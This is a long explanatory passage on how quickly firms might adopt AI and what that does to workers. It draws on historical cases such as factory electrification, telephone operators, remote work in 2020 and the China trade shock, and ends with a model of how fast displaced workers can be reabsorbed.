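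AI teams also still coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that the output of a team of agents grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. That power is c in the example's formula, so the best AI-only firm would have two to five copies. Another study they cite found that teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks in test workflows, as agents misunderstood each other, lost information or failed to check results. These estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. The human figure of 0.75 is also assumed rather than measured, so nobody can say how far today's AI is from the point where human firms would disappear.

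The early evidence on firms is mixed. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable startups, which suggests that AI is changing the make-up of firms before it replaces them. Freelance platforms are closer to a sudden shift, because a freelancer has no team to make up for gaps in skill. Work and earnings on these platforms fell after generative AI arrived, and the remaining jobs became more complex. But in July 2026, the best AI agents still failed at most of the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects.

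### AI workers that need little integration

An AI-run firm avoids the slow work of changing an existing one. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argued that a sufficiently capable AI worker might avoid much of that work too. It predicted AI able to do the work of a remote colleague by about 2027. This "drop-in remote worker" would use the same email, documents and software as a human employee. Aschenbrenner expected it to come from giving models enough memory to learn about a company, more time to think, and full use of a computer.

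Aschenbrenner thought that fitting weaker tools into firms might take longer than developing the drop-in worker. If so, many firms would go straight from using little AI to using a great deal of it, and the economic effect would arrive in a jump, which he compared to a "sonic boom".

For example, an insurer might need two years to rebuild its claims department around a tool that could do 20% of the work. After 18 months, with the tool still not in use, an agent appears that can do 60% of the work and takes only three months to deploy. In month 21, AI goes from doing none of the department's work to doing 60%, skipping the 20% stage. If the agent had also needed two years, the insurer would have had until month 42 to plan for it. In the toy model from the start of this reference, cutting the lag from 24 months to six within a year would multiply use by about 20, compared with 3.3 if the lag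 stayed the same.

Adoption could also speed up because AI agents can be copied. A company that hires 100 people has to train all 100, but once one agent has learned the company's procedures, its copies can start with everything it has learned. Much of the onboarding would then be done with the first agent, and the company could add the next 99 as fast as it found work for them.

Drop-in AI workers would have a large effect, but only on certain kinds of work. Epoch AI used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in US occupations and found that people could do about 34% of the tasks remotely. Only 13% of occupations had five remote tasks as their five most important. An AI worker could fully replace a remote employee in those occupations. In most others it would take over part of a job, and the employer would still have to reorganise the rest, which is the slow process that drop-in workers are supposed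 to avoid.

Epoch AI also estimated that automating all remote tasks would roughly double US output in a pessimistic case and raise it more than tenfold in an optimistic one. Both cases assume that AI increases the amount of remote work done by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They differ mainly in how easily remote work can replace other work, and the optimistic case relies partly on how well the economy coped with the shift to working from home in 2020.

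The pessimistic estimate also depends on whether the people AI replaces find other work. In Epoch AI's formula for that case, the 66% of work that isn't remote limits output, so even unlimited remote work would raise output to only 1/0.66, or 1.52, times its earlier level. Epoch AI then assumes that half of the displaced workers move to work that isn't remote, which raises the number of people doing such work from 66 to 83 in every 100, and output to about 1.9 times its earlier level. More than two fifths of the gain comes from this move. If it took many years, the same technology would bring slower growth and more unemployment.

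The agents of 2026 partly fit Aschenbrenner's description. Coding agents work in the same files and with the same tools as programmers, which probably helps explain why OpenAI's researchers could increase their use of these agents so quickly.

Elsewhere, the agents often aren't good enough, even for freelance projects that don't require dealing with colleagues. Imas and colleagues cite tests in banking, consulting, law and medicine in which models scored 67% on tasks they could answer in one go but 24% on work with many steps. If drop-in AI workers do arrive in most occupations, the present overhang could become irrelevant, because firms would no longer need to finish adopting the weaker tools.

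The argument also makes hiring sound too easy. New employees need permissions, have to learn habits that nobody has written down, and depend on colleagues who may not want to help. A manager whose influence comes from controlling certain data has as much reason to withhold it from an AI agent as from a human analyst. Better AI does not remove that obstacle. A new firm would have no such managers, so the change might come through established firms going bankrupt instead of adapting. It could then happen only as fast as new firms can win customers.

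The drop-in worker may also arrive gradually. If agents improve broadly, as the MIT study suggests, they may first be good enough for a few junior roles, then for more roles or for work with less supervision. Firms still installing older tools could then switch to agents one role at a time. Adoption is more likely to jump if agents stay below the reliability employers require and then pass it for many roles within a few months.

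### Recessions as triggers

A recession could also lead many firms to reorganise at once, even if AI has not improved, because it lowers the cost of reorganising for many of them in the same year. When business is good, reorganising a department means turning customers away. In a recession, staff have time to spare and the firm may be cutting jobs anyway. Suppose a reorganisation would save 20 a year for five years, or 100 in total. If it costs 120 in lost sales during a boom but only 50 during a slump, the firm should wait for the slump.

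The bunching matters because more people need new work at the same time. If a technology eliminates a million jobs evenly over ten years, 100,000 people a year need other work. If nine tenths of those losses fall in two recession years, an average of 450,000 people need other work in each of those years.

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found bunching of this kind in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020). They tracked US employment in routine jobs, such as office clerk or machine operator, which consist largely of well-defined procedures. Roughly nine tenths of the losses in these jobs since the mid-1980s occurred within a year or so of a recession. The jobs had come back after earlier recessions, but mostly did not after those of 1991, 2001 and 2008–09. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that the lack of a rebound in routine jobs accounts for the weak recovery of total employment after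 those three recessions.

The pattern shows when the jobs disappeared, but it doesn't show that firms replaced people with machines at that time. Many routine jobs are in manufacturing, which shrinks in most recessions whatever happens to technology. Import competition could also have kept some of the jobs from returning.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested the explanation in other countries in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017). If technology were responsible, jobless recoveries should have occurred wherever firms had computers and robots. They studied recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. After the recent recessions, employment did not recover more slowly in industries with more routine work or in those more exposed to robots. This seriously weakens any claim that recessions generally speed up automation, but the American pattern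 could still be real. Strong job protection in some of the other countries might have kept firms there from using recessions to automate.

Better evidence on what firms did comes from job advertisements. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared online advertisements from 2007 with those from 2010 to 2015. The share asking for education or experience rose about five percentage points more in US cities that the 2008–09 recession hit badly than in those it hit mildly. Requests for computer skills also rose more in the badly hit cities. The difference was still there at the end of 2015, when unemployment had fallen a long way.

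Hershbein and Kahn also found that investment rose more where requirements rose more, and that the change was strongest in routine office work. These findings suggest that firms replaced some routine work with technology and looked for people with greater skills to work with it. Because the study compares cities within one country, a national trend towards higher requirements can't explain the result.

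A simpler explanation is that employers ask for more when they have many applicants. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found evidence of this in *Upskilling: Do Employers Demand Greater Skill When Workers Are Plentiful?* (2020). One of their tests used the return of troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which increased the number of job seekers in some places for reasons unrelated to local technology. Employers there raised their requirements. The larger supply of applicants probably explains part of what Hershbein and Kahn observed, but it is a weaker explanation for the extra investment and for requirements that stayed high for years. The recession probably did speed up technological change in some American offices, though the advertisements can't show how many jobs this eliminated.

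All of this evidence concerns earlier technologies, and AI differs in ways that could make firms more or less likely to adopt it in a recession. A firm can rent AI by the month, so it needs less credit than it would to buy machines. This matters in a recession, when banks lend less and managers cut investment. The largest cost of adopting AI is often the staff time spent reorganising work, and staff have more time to spare when business is slow. But firms short of money may cancel training and software projects that won't pay off for years. Unemployment also tends to hold down wages, which reduces the savings from replacing people.

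The effect would also depend on what firms had prepared. A company that had organised its data and tested agents in a few teams could respond to a fall in sales by extending the agents to whole departments, and later decide not to rehire. One that had only bought chatbot accounts would have little to extend. A recession that came after many firms had made these preparations would therefore cause more lasting job losses than an earlier one, even if sales fell by the same amount.

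Recessions could make the other routes to sudden change more dangerous too. Reorganising becomes profitable for different firms at different times, which normally spreads out the job losses. But firms that had put off a profitable reorganisation to avoid the disruption could all go ahead with it in the same slump. Human-run firms that were only just competing with AI-run ones could also fail together when sales fell. Displaced workers would then be looking for jobs when few employers were hiring.

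## What earlier technologies and shocks show

Long lags are normal for new technologies. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies arrived faster. These lags measure only when a technology reaches a country, so they are little help in estimating how long firms there take to use it well. Individual cases are more useful for judging whether slow adoption can suddenly speed up, and who gets hurt when it does.

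### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known comparison in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). As History News Network summarises it, electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected each machine to a shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to 1883. At first, owners simply replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200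 looms. In the 1890s, some factories began to use several motors, each driving a short shaft for a group of machines.

The largest gains came when each machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be lighter, single-story buildings, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. One department could also stop for changes while the others kept working.

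This arrangement took about four decades to spread widely, mainly because the old factories still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that replacing a serviceable plant built for steam or water power was unprofitable. Suppose an old factory costs 100 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost 80 to run plus 30 a year for the building. The owner should keep the old factory, because the new one would cost 110 in total. A firm that needs a new building anyway would choose electricity, because a new steam factory would cost 130. Electric factories can then spread only as fast as firms expand or their buildings wear out. But if cheaper power cuts the running cost of the electric factory from 80 to 65, its total cost falls to 95, and every owner in this position should rebuild at once.

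Productivity growth in US manufacturing rose sharply after the First World War. Output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Large regional power stations had made electricity much cheaper, and firms were investing heavily in new plants. Industrial wages were also 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, after 1920 than a decade earlier, mostly because the war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe.

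Devine's figures, which set 1879 at 100, show the break in the trend:

| Year | Hours worked in manufacturing | Output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 184 | 270 | 146 |
| 1909 | 256 | 426 | 167 |
| 1919 | 320 | 598 | 187 |
| 1929 | 305 | 980 | 322 |

The spread of electric motors sped up much less than productivity did. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930. David and Wright put it at just over 50% in 1919. Fitting the simple S-curve to these figures gives a growth rate, k, of about 0.12 a year before 1919 and 0.13 afterwards. Productivity surged because firms used motors in better-designed factories, so tracking only electricity's share of power would have missed the change. The Census Bureau's count of firms using AI could miss a similar change in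 how firms use it.

That count gave a k of about 0.5 a year for AI, four times the value for electric power. But a firm that uses AI for one small task counts fully in the Census figure, while a factory that electrified one small machine added very little to electricity's share of power. AI is therefore spreading faster than electricity did, but probably not four times as fast in ways that matter for productivity.

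Newer research contradicts part of the usual story. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared industries by how much energy they used before electrification, and counties by how close they were to early hydroelectric sites. They found that electricity raised labour productivity quickly, and that new equipment and changes in organisation soon followed. In Damron's data on individual North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926, those that electrified also increased their productivity and output relative to those that didn't.

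These findings are compatible with a long national delay if most of the delay came before factories electrified. Factories near cheap hydroelectric power may also have had the most to gain. If AI is similar, the dip in the productivity J-curve could be fairly short for each firm, and the benefits would spread slowly mostly because many firms had not yet started. That would make a rapid catch-up more plausible than David's account suggests, because if many firms started together, results would appear within a few years.

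Electrification had mixed effects on workers. Total factory hours rose by 25% in the decade before 1919, then fell by 5% between 1919 and 1929 while output grew by 64%. Fiszbein and colleagues found that employment grew along with output where firms had initially been small, but that productivity rose without employment growth where they had been large. *Taking technology to task* finds that jobs that depended on dexterity, in the middle of the skill range, lost ground to both higher- and lower-skilled work. Yet over the longer run, electricity also drew people into factories. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2019) attributes to electricity 28% of the rise in manufacturing's share of US employment between 1910 and 1940, and 16% of the fall in agriculture's share.

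Countries that started later could move faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a latecomer can adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, but American firms gained more. David and Wright suspect this was partly because American firms had more experienced managers and a good supply of high-school graduates. Firms that adopt AI late may also gain less if they can buy the finished tools but not the skills to organise work around them.

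The comparison with AI is weakest on the main cause of the delay. A law firm can use a language model without tearing down its office. Its old software and procedures also still work, but replacing them costs far less than replacing a factory. In addition, the surge of the 1920s came when labour was scarce, so workers displaced from one factory had a better chance of finding other work than they would have had in a slump.

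### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's paper on electricity was an answer to this puzzle. David and Wright estimated that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through its factories by the start of the 20th century. In 1979, computers provided only 0.56% of the services that firms got from all their durable equipment, so it was too early to expect a large effect on productivity.

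US productivity growth then roughly doubled for about a decade from the mid-1990s, before falling back. That fits David's argument, but the surge was smaller and shorter than the 1920s surge in manufacturing. David and Wright had warned in 1999 that a resemblance between the early stages of two technologies does not show how fast the newer one will spread or whether a surge must follow. Likewise, weak productivity figures today are compatible with a later surge from AI, but the history of electricity is not evidence that one is coming.

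### Telephone operators

By 1910, about nine in ten telephone operators in the United States were women, most of them aged 25 or younger. They connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Automatic switching, which lets callers dial numbers themselves, dates from the early 1890s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in 1919. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that 32% of telephones in AT&T's Bell system were on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and that the last ones switched in 1978.

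For most of its first 25 years, automatic telephone switching was not an overhang in the useful sense. AT&T began testing automatic equipment in 1902 and found that it cost more and performed worse than operators. The equipment later improved, while manual switching became more expensive as the network grew. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible pairs to connect, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Operators in big cities had to learn more switchboard positions and pass calls through more colleagues. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities, where this problem was worst.

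Each local change to dial service was abrupt. A telephone company typically spent two or three years getting approval from regulators, installing equipment, handing out dial telephones and printing new directories. Then, in a few minutes, technicians cut the wires from the old switchboard and connected them to the new equipment. Similar cities could make the change many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939.

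Feigenbaum and Gross studied about 2,800 American cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. In cities of this size, the whole network usually switched at once, and the number of young women working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The national totals from the same census data look very different.

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Of whom white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 |
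|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 |

The number of telephone operators grew by 35% in the first decade of automation, because people were making more calls and most cities had not switched yet. In 1940 it was only 16% below its 1930 level, but the number of young operators had fallen by about 60%. The remaining work, such as long-distance calls and emergencies, needed more experience. National employment in an occupation can therefore look healthy for years while machines replace people in one city after another, and entry-level jobs can fall much more than jobs overall.

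Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women who already had these jobs from one census to the next, using family trees on a genealogy website. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, women from the cities that switched were about eight percentage points less likely to be operators. Among those over 25, the chance of having any job was about seven points lower. Those who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have been in.

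The effects would probably have been worse if turnover among operators had not been so high, reaching 40% a year. At that rate, only 36% of the women employed when preparations began would still have been there after two years, and 22% after three. A company that needed to cut 80% of its operators could have made most of the reduction by not replacing those who left. But the women who stayed longest had made a career of the job and had the most to lose. A US Women's Bureau survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 had found work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between or had taken a pay cut.

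Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. The share of them in work did not fall measurably in the cities that switched. For every 100 operator jobs lost among young working women, there were about 34 more jobs as typists and secretaries and 54 more as waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for available workers. The switch lowered the pay of the average young woman's occupation by about 1%, and by about 2% for those aged 16 to 20.

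Feigenbaum and Gross's finding that employment held up is uncertain. Their estimate of the effect was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide enough that they could not rule out, at the usual level of confidence, a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost. Losses also seem to have exceeded new jobs in cities dominated by manufacturing and during the Great Depression, when there was less other work for young women.

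Feigenbaum and Gross point out that local operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most people whose work is at risk today, so in that respect the case is encouraging. But automatic switching did a single task, and the young women who could no longer become operators could still become typists. AI can do much of the work of typists, secretaries and customer service staff, so the jobs that absorbed people in the 1920s and 1930s could all shrink at once. AT&T's regional companies also adopted the technology one city at a time, over decades and after years of preparation, while a new AI model usually becomes available to firms in most places on the same day.

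### Remote work in 2020

Before 2020, many people already had the broadband, laptops and video calls they needed to work from home. In 2020, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Yet according to Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, in *The Evolution of Work from Home* (2023), Americans spent only about 7% of paid workdays at home in 2019. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices, the share rose to about 60% within two months. By mid-2023 it had settled at 28%.

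That is four times the 2019 share and ten times the share in the mid-1990s. Working from home therefore grew about 2.5-fold in the quarter-century before the pandemic. At that pace, another fourfold increase would have taken more than 35 years. In the toy model at the start of this reference, the pandemic increase corresponds to the lag shrinking by decades in one spring.

The pandemic also gave an unusually good measure of how much of the unused capability for remote work was worth using. Remote work rose by roughly 53 percentage points, and 21 points of that rise, or about two fifths, lasted. People and employers gave up the rest once they had a choice. Some of it, such as remote lessons for young children, had probably never been worthwhile. Similarly, if every firm had to use AI for everything it could technically do, much of that use would probably disappear as soon as the requirement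 ended.

*Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021), which draws on a survey of about 30,000 Americans, helps explain why firms hadn't already adopted the remote work that outlasted the pandemic. Most people found that working from home went better than they had expected, and the stigma attached to it faded. Workers also spent time and money setting up at home, typically about two working days and more than $500. This investment was small compared with the benefits, so the main obstacles had been habit, mistaken expectations and the awkwardness of being the only person on a team who wasn't in the office. The pandemic removed that last obstacle by sending nearly everyone home together.

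The shift to remote work in 2020 is the clearest case here of people suddenly taking up an overhang. Many people already knew that remote work was possible, but they used it far less than turned out to be worthwhile, and most of the change came within weeks. It also shows that a sudden catch-up need not bring mass unemployment. The recession of 2020 destroyed millions of jobs, but mainly because people stopped going to restaurants, shops and hotels, and remote work saved many other jobs. The lasting losses fell largely on people who had not chosen the change, such as the owners of city-centre shops and offices. Barrero, Bloom and Davis expected spending in major city centres to fall by 5% to 10%.

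The shift to remote work during the pandemic is a poor guide to AI adoption for two reasons. First, remote work changed where people did their jobs but not who did them, so firms needed little reorganisation and didn't have to replace anyone. Second, the emergency left firms no alternative. An event would force firms to use AI in the same way only if it made workers unavailable or too expensive, as the end of mass immigration partly did for American factories in the 1920s. Without such an event, a firm that doubts AI can keep working as before.

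A milder version is still possible. Many firms expect little of AI because they tried it years ago or only on a small scale. If a few competitors showed that it worked well, others could quickly raise their expectations, and firms across an industry that had seemed uninterested might adopt it at about the same time. The remote work case suggests that this would happen fastest where adoption requires only a change of habit and where being first is awkward, such as when a client has to accept work produced with AI's help.

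### Import competition from China

The rise of Chinese exports was a trade shock rather than a technological one, but it is the best example of how local harm can be severe when national totals are modest. China began opening its economy in 1978. Its exports took off in the 1990s after further reforms and grew faster still after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Before the reforms, China had a large workforce but little access to foreign technology or customers, so much productive capacity went unused. US imports from China grew more than twelvefold between 1991 and 2007, doubling about every four and a half years.

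David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in *The China Syndrome* (2013). Some had many factories making goods that China also exported, such as furniture or toys, and others had few. They used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand. Places facing more competition lost more manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, and their residents drew more disability and other government benefits. Chinese imports accounted for about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

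A later study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, including these three economists, estimated that 2 to 2.4 million jobs were lost between 1999 and 2011. That is at most about 200,000 a year, in a country where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Few people would have noticed the losses if they had been spread evenly.

The job losses from Chinese competition were concentrated in towns that depended on one or two industries. When a furniture factory closed, its suppliers and the local shops lost business too, and relatively few people moved away. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the growth in competition had levelled off by about 2010, but that employment in the worst-hit places was still depressed in 2019. Other places did better. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2019 that competition from China had moved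 American jobs from manufacturing to services, and from the middle of the country to the coasts. Americans in general also paid less for the goods. These gains did little to help older factory workers in towns whose factories had closed.

The growth of Chinese imports shows that a change can do harm without being very sudden. It took more than 15 years, which is slow by the standards of AI, yet some places could not adjust fast enough. Because the effects differed by place, a national average of job losses is a poor test for dislocation.

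The mechanism also resembles one way AI adoption might become sudden. Chinese competition affected American furniture makers because customers switched to other suppliers, which did not require the furniture makers to reorganise. AI-run firms could take business from human-run ones in the same way, without any existing company changing its processes.

AI's effects will probably be less concentrated by place than those of import competition, since nearly every city has accountants, programmers and office staff. Large cities with many kinds of employers also tend to recover more easily than towns with one factory. But some office work, such as call centres and insurance processing, is concentrated in particular places. Losses could also be concentrated by occupation or age, as they were among telephone operators. And while a country can slow imports with tariffs, it would be harder to keep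 out an AI service that firms use over the internet.

### A search for overhangs in other technologies

A few well-known cases can't show how common sudden catch-up is, because people remember the dramatic ones. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for examples more systematically. His *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) opens by answering no to the question in its title.

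Heninger considered what would happen if governments banned progress in AI for five years and then lifted the ban completely. Computer hardware would have improved in the meantime, so developers might quickly train much more powerful systems and return to the earlier trend. To see whether this had happened with other technologies, he looked through several hundred graphs, mostly from a database with 135 entries on technology costs and production and from 21 case studies of technical progress. He searched for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause, then a rapid return to the trend because some important input had kept improving.

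The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while aircraft makers developed the jet engine. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Land speed records attract little money, so someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car much sooner if the record had mattered more.

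Heninger gives several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers leave a field once it is banned. The input may also improve more slowly if the banned technology was one of its main uses, as would probably happen with AI chips during a pause in AI.

None of these reasons applies to a gap between capability and use. Developers are not pausing, investors have not lost interest, and the models are improving while firms hesitate to adopt them. Heninger looked for catch-up in a technology's performance, whereas a capability overhang closes when people make fuller use of what already exists. His search would not have counted electrification, dial telephones or remote work even if their use had jumped suddenly, because no ban or war had held back their technical development.

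Some of the cases he set aside are more relevant to the use of AI than the one he considered closest. Progress in optical cables followed almost exactly the pattern he was looking for: a trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. He excluded them because the pause came from the technology itself. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, but the fourth needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and then brought faster growth. Similarly, some factories had to change their power supply, building and layout together, and a firm may gain little from AI until it has reorganised several steps of its work.

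One commenter on Heninger's post objected that a flat "No" was misleading when the post itself described a partial example. Another argued that long pauses in important technologies are so rare that the lack of examples proves little. On this view, the question is how often catch-up follows a pause, and nearly all of Heninger's graphs contained no suitable pause. This objection is strong, and it makes his search weak evidence even on his own question.

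Warships were the most interesting counterexample. Treaties limited battleship building between the world wars, while aircraft kept improving. One reader calculated that American aircraft carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked into it and found a pattern like an overhang in figures for the US navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He concluded that the figures were too unreliable to settle the matter. The United States built so many ships mainly because it was at war, so the growth reflects spending more than a backlog of technology.

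Other readers thought that overhangs were ordinary. A technology usually needs several inputs, and the early ones go unused until the last one arrives. The ancient world had a toy steam engine, for example, but practical engines needed better metals and more knowledge of physics. Others pointed to deep learning, where researchers have often set new records soon after faster hardware let them try methods that had been too slow. Heninger replied that a series of separate advances is different from catch-up after a ban. He is right about the policy he was studying, but when the question is whether a technology can be used, it matters little whether the missing piece was a law, a method or a reorganised office.

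In his search, sudden jumps in technical progress were uncommon and were more likely to follow a period of accelerating growth than a pause. If AI use follows the same pattern, the warning sign would be accelerating growth in serious use within firms. A long period of disappointing adoption would not by itself suggest that a jump was coming.

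## How fast displaced workers can be reabsorbed

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people will eventually lose their jobs to AI, and employers and colleges can move 100 people a year into new work. If the jobs disappear evenly over ten years, all 100 people displaced each year can move into new work. If the jobs disappear over two years, 800 people are still waiting at the end of the second year, and the last of them will wait another eight. The speed of adoption can therefore matter even if it doesn't change the final amount of automation.

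### A queue for new work

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models such a queue for a whole economy. It assumes that AI will eventually take over 35% of all work and has already taken over a tenth of that 35%. Adoption then follows the S-curve from the start of this reference, at a pace of κa(1 − a), where a is the share of the 35% that AI has taken over and κ is the speed of adoption.

For each worker's worth of tasks that AI takes over, one worker loses a job. The share of the workforce displaced each year is therefore

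0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a)

This rate peaks at 0.35κ/4 a year, at the halfway point. Levy Yeyati compares a slower path, where κ is 0.30, with a faster one, where κ is 1.

| | Slower path | Faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Time until displacement peaks | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Share of the workforce displaced in a year, at the peak | 2.6% | 8.8% |
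| Share of the workforce displaced in total | 31.5% | 31.5% |

The Census Bureau's count of US firms using AI has been growing at a pace of about 0.5, between the two. At that pace, displacement in the model would peak at 4.4% of the workforce a year, but a firm that starts using AI doesn't necessarily displace anyone.

Displaced workers then have to retrain or find some other way into new work. If U people are waiting and at most Z can finish each year, the number who finish is

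Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

The figure of 1.26 a year comes from records of US government-funded training, and means people take about nine and a half months on average to finish when the system isn't crowded. As the queue grows, the number who finish each year approaches Z but can't exceed it, so each person takes longer.

| People waiting, as a multiple of yearly capacity | Average time to finish at that queue length |
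|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.5 months |
| 1 | 17 months |
| 2 | 26 months |
| 4 | 48 months |

In the main comparison, Levy Yeyati sets Z, the largest share of the workforce that can move into new work each year, at 2.6%, the same as peak annual displacement on the slower path. On the faster path, 28% of the workforce loses work within 4.4 years, but at most 11.5% can move into new work in that time, so at least 16.5% must be waiting or have given up. On the slower path, the same share loses work over 14.6 years, long enough for up to 38% to move.

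Displaced workers who find new jobs at the same time as each other also push down each other's pay. In the model, if employment rises by a fifth in the part of the economy that takes in displaced workers, wages there fall by about 11%. Initially, the faster path makes this wage cut happen sooner.

A displaced worker gets a chance to leave the labour force with some support, such as disability insurance or early retirement, about once every three and a half years on average. The worker takes it if it is worth more than staying. A longer queue or lower pay makes staying less attractive, so more people leave.

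### What the faster path costs

Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to match a US survey, so that 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slower path. With those settings, the predicted share on the faster path is 26%. Lasting exits rise from 2.5% of the whole workforce on the slower path to 8.2% on the faster one. With half as much capacity, 24% of displaced workers leave on the slower path and 45% on the faster one.

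Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI years earlier, though both paths end at the same level of productivity. Levy Yeyati calculates that, if only market output counts, the remaining productivity gain would have to be 12.0% for its earlier arrival to make up for the extra losses. Extra exits account for 8.1 percentage points of this and extra time between jobs for 3.8, with the remainder due to rounding.

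The break-even gain for welfare is 7.2%, which accounts for the time that people who leave work gain for rest, family and unpaid work. Levy Yeyati values this time at 58% of the earnings they give up, based on an experiment with job applicants. The remaining 42% of the exit cost contributes 3.4 percentage points to the break-even gain, and time between jobs contributes the other 3.8.

Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three estimates of the gain from AI. One, based on the hours workers say they save, is 1.4%. The other two, from the OECD, are 4.1% and 9.4% over ten years. Only the highest would justify the faster path on welfare grounds, and none would on output alone. But if AI added three percentage points to growth each year, the lower end of Inference Magazine's forecast, the total would pass 12% within four years. Whether faster adoption is worthwhile therefore depends heavily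 on how productive AI is. AI that productive might also take over more than 35% of work, and at 45% the thresholds rise to 9.9% for welfare and 17.4% for output.

Firms have little reason to take the queue into account. At the peak of the slower path, each additional displaced worker loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings and costs others in the queue another 1.29 years, or about $95,000 at the model's average pay. If the firm waited five years, the cost to others would fall to 0.46 years of earnings. A firm that pays none of these costs will automate at the peak even when waiting would be better for society.

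The break-even gain is a poor measure of how badly workers fare. Halving the capacity to reabsorb workers raises the break-even gain from 7.2% to 9.0%, but cutting that capacity to a sixth raises it only to 7.6%. With so little capacity, many people leave the labour force even on the slower path, so slowing down helps less.

### How far to trust the model

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counted 7.4 million US workers, about 2.5 million a year, who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their workplace closed or moved, their position was abolished or there was too little work. By comparison, with roughly 160 million people in work, the slower path would displace about 4.2 million in its peak year and the faster one 14 million. These would add to ordinary displacement, which the model leaves out.

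The least certain part is capacity, the number of displaced workers the United States can move into new jobs each year. Nobody has measured it, and Levy Yeyati assumed the shape of the queue formula instead of estimating it. Most people find work without formal retraining, so the limit may be the number of vacancies, which can grow quickly in a booming economy. If capacity grew by 5% a year, the welfare threshold would fall to 6.5%. Doubling capacity from the start would reduce it to 3.4%, so a mistake about capacity could change the conclusion.

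The 8% exit rate is also uncertain. It comes from a January 2024 survey, which counted people who were out of the labour force at that moment. Some may have returned later, and others may have left after finding a new job, a possibility the model excludes. It is also unknown how crowded the queue was at the time. Levy Yeyati repeated the calculation with half and twice the assumed crowding, and the welfare threshold stayed between 7.1% and 7.9%. The output threshold varied more, from 8.4% to 12.1%.

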